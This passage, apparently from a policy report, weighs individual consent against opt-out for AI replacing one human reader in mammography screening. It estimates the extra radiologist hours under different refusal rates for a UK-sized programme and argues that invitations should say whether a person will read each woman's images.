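The main argument for individual consent is that replacing a human reader changes the service a woman receives, which may matter to her even if average results improve. Asking for consent also makes her more likely to know about the AI before something goes wrong. With an opt-out, a programme treats silence as agreement, even from women who never read the letter or didn't understand it.

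However, programmes don't ask women to approve other details of how they read mammograms. A woman can't choose her radiologist, and most of the Australians in the choice experiment didn't know that two people would read her images. Consent could also become a routine signature at the appointment, with little time to think. Public notice lets a programme explain the AI once, in several languages, and gives those who object a way to refuse.

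Choosing between an opt-out and a consent rule would greatly affect workload, because undecided women count as accepting under an opt-out and as refusing under a consent rule. In the three AI studies that counted refusals, at most 0.5% of women opted out. By contrast, 36% of the Norwegian respondents did not say they were willing to join a study of AI support, though only 9.5% refused outright.

The table applies these rates to a programme the size of the UK's, screening two million women a year, in which AI has replaced one of the two readers. Each woman who declined AI would need one extra human reading. The estimates are based on a generous one minute per reading and leave out arbitration and administration.

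| Share of women who keep two human readers | Extra human readings a year | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5%, the highest opt-out rate in the studies | 10,000 | About 170 hours |
| 9.5%, the outright refusals in Norway | 190,000 | About 3,200 hours |
| 36%, if undecided women also count as refusing | 720,000 | 12,000 hours |

The first figure is about a tenth of one radiologist's working year, which even a programme short of readers could manage. The last is about seven working years and would cancel 36% of the saving. Survey answers are a poor guide to what women would do when handed a form, but the comparison shows why a short-staffed programme would prefer an opt-out. The administrative work might be a bigger burden than the extra reading, since staff would have to record each refusal and make sure the images reached a second person. Women who opted out might also wait longer for results.

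Telling women about the AI and letting them opt out seems reasonable while a radiologist still reads every mammogram, which is the condition most women set. The case for asking each woman's consent is stronger when nobody will look at the mammograms the AI rates as low-risk. A programme could also meet many of women's objections by offering one human reading on request. If AI cleared 5,900 of 10,000 women, it would save 11,800 readings compared with double reading. Even if all 5,900 asked for a human reading, the programme would keep half of that saving.

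Either approach depends on what women learn from the invitation. "AI-assisted screening" could mean two radiologists with AI support or a system that clears most mammograms by itself. A woman can make a meaningful choice only if she learns from the invitation whether a person will look at her images regardless of the AI's score and, if not, how to request this.
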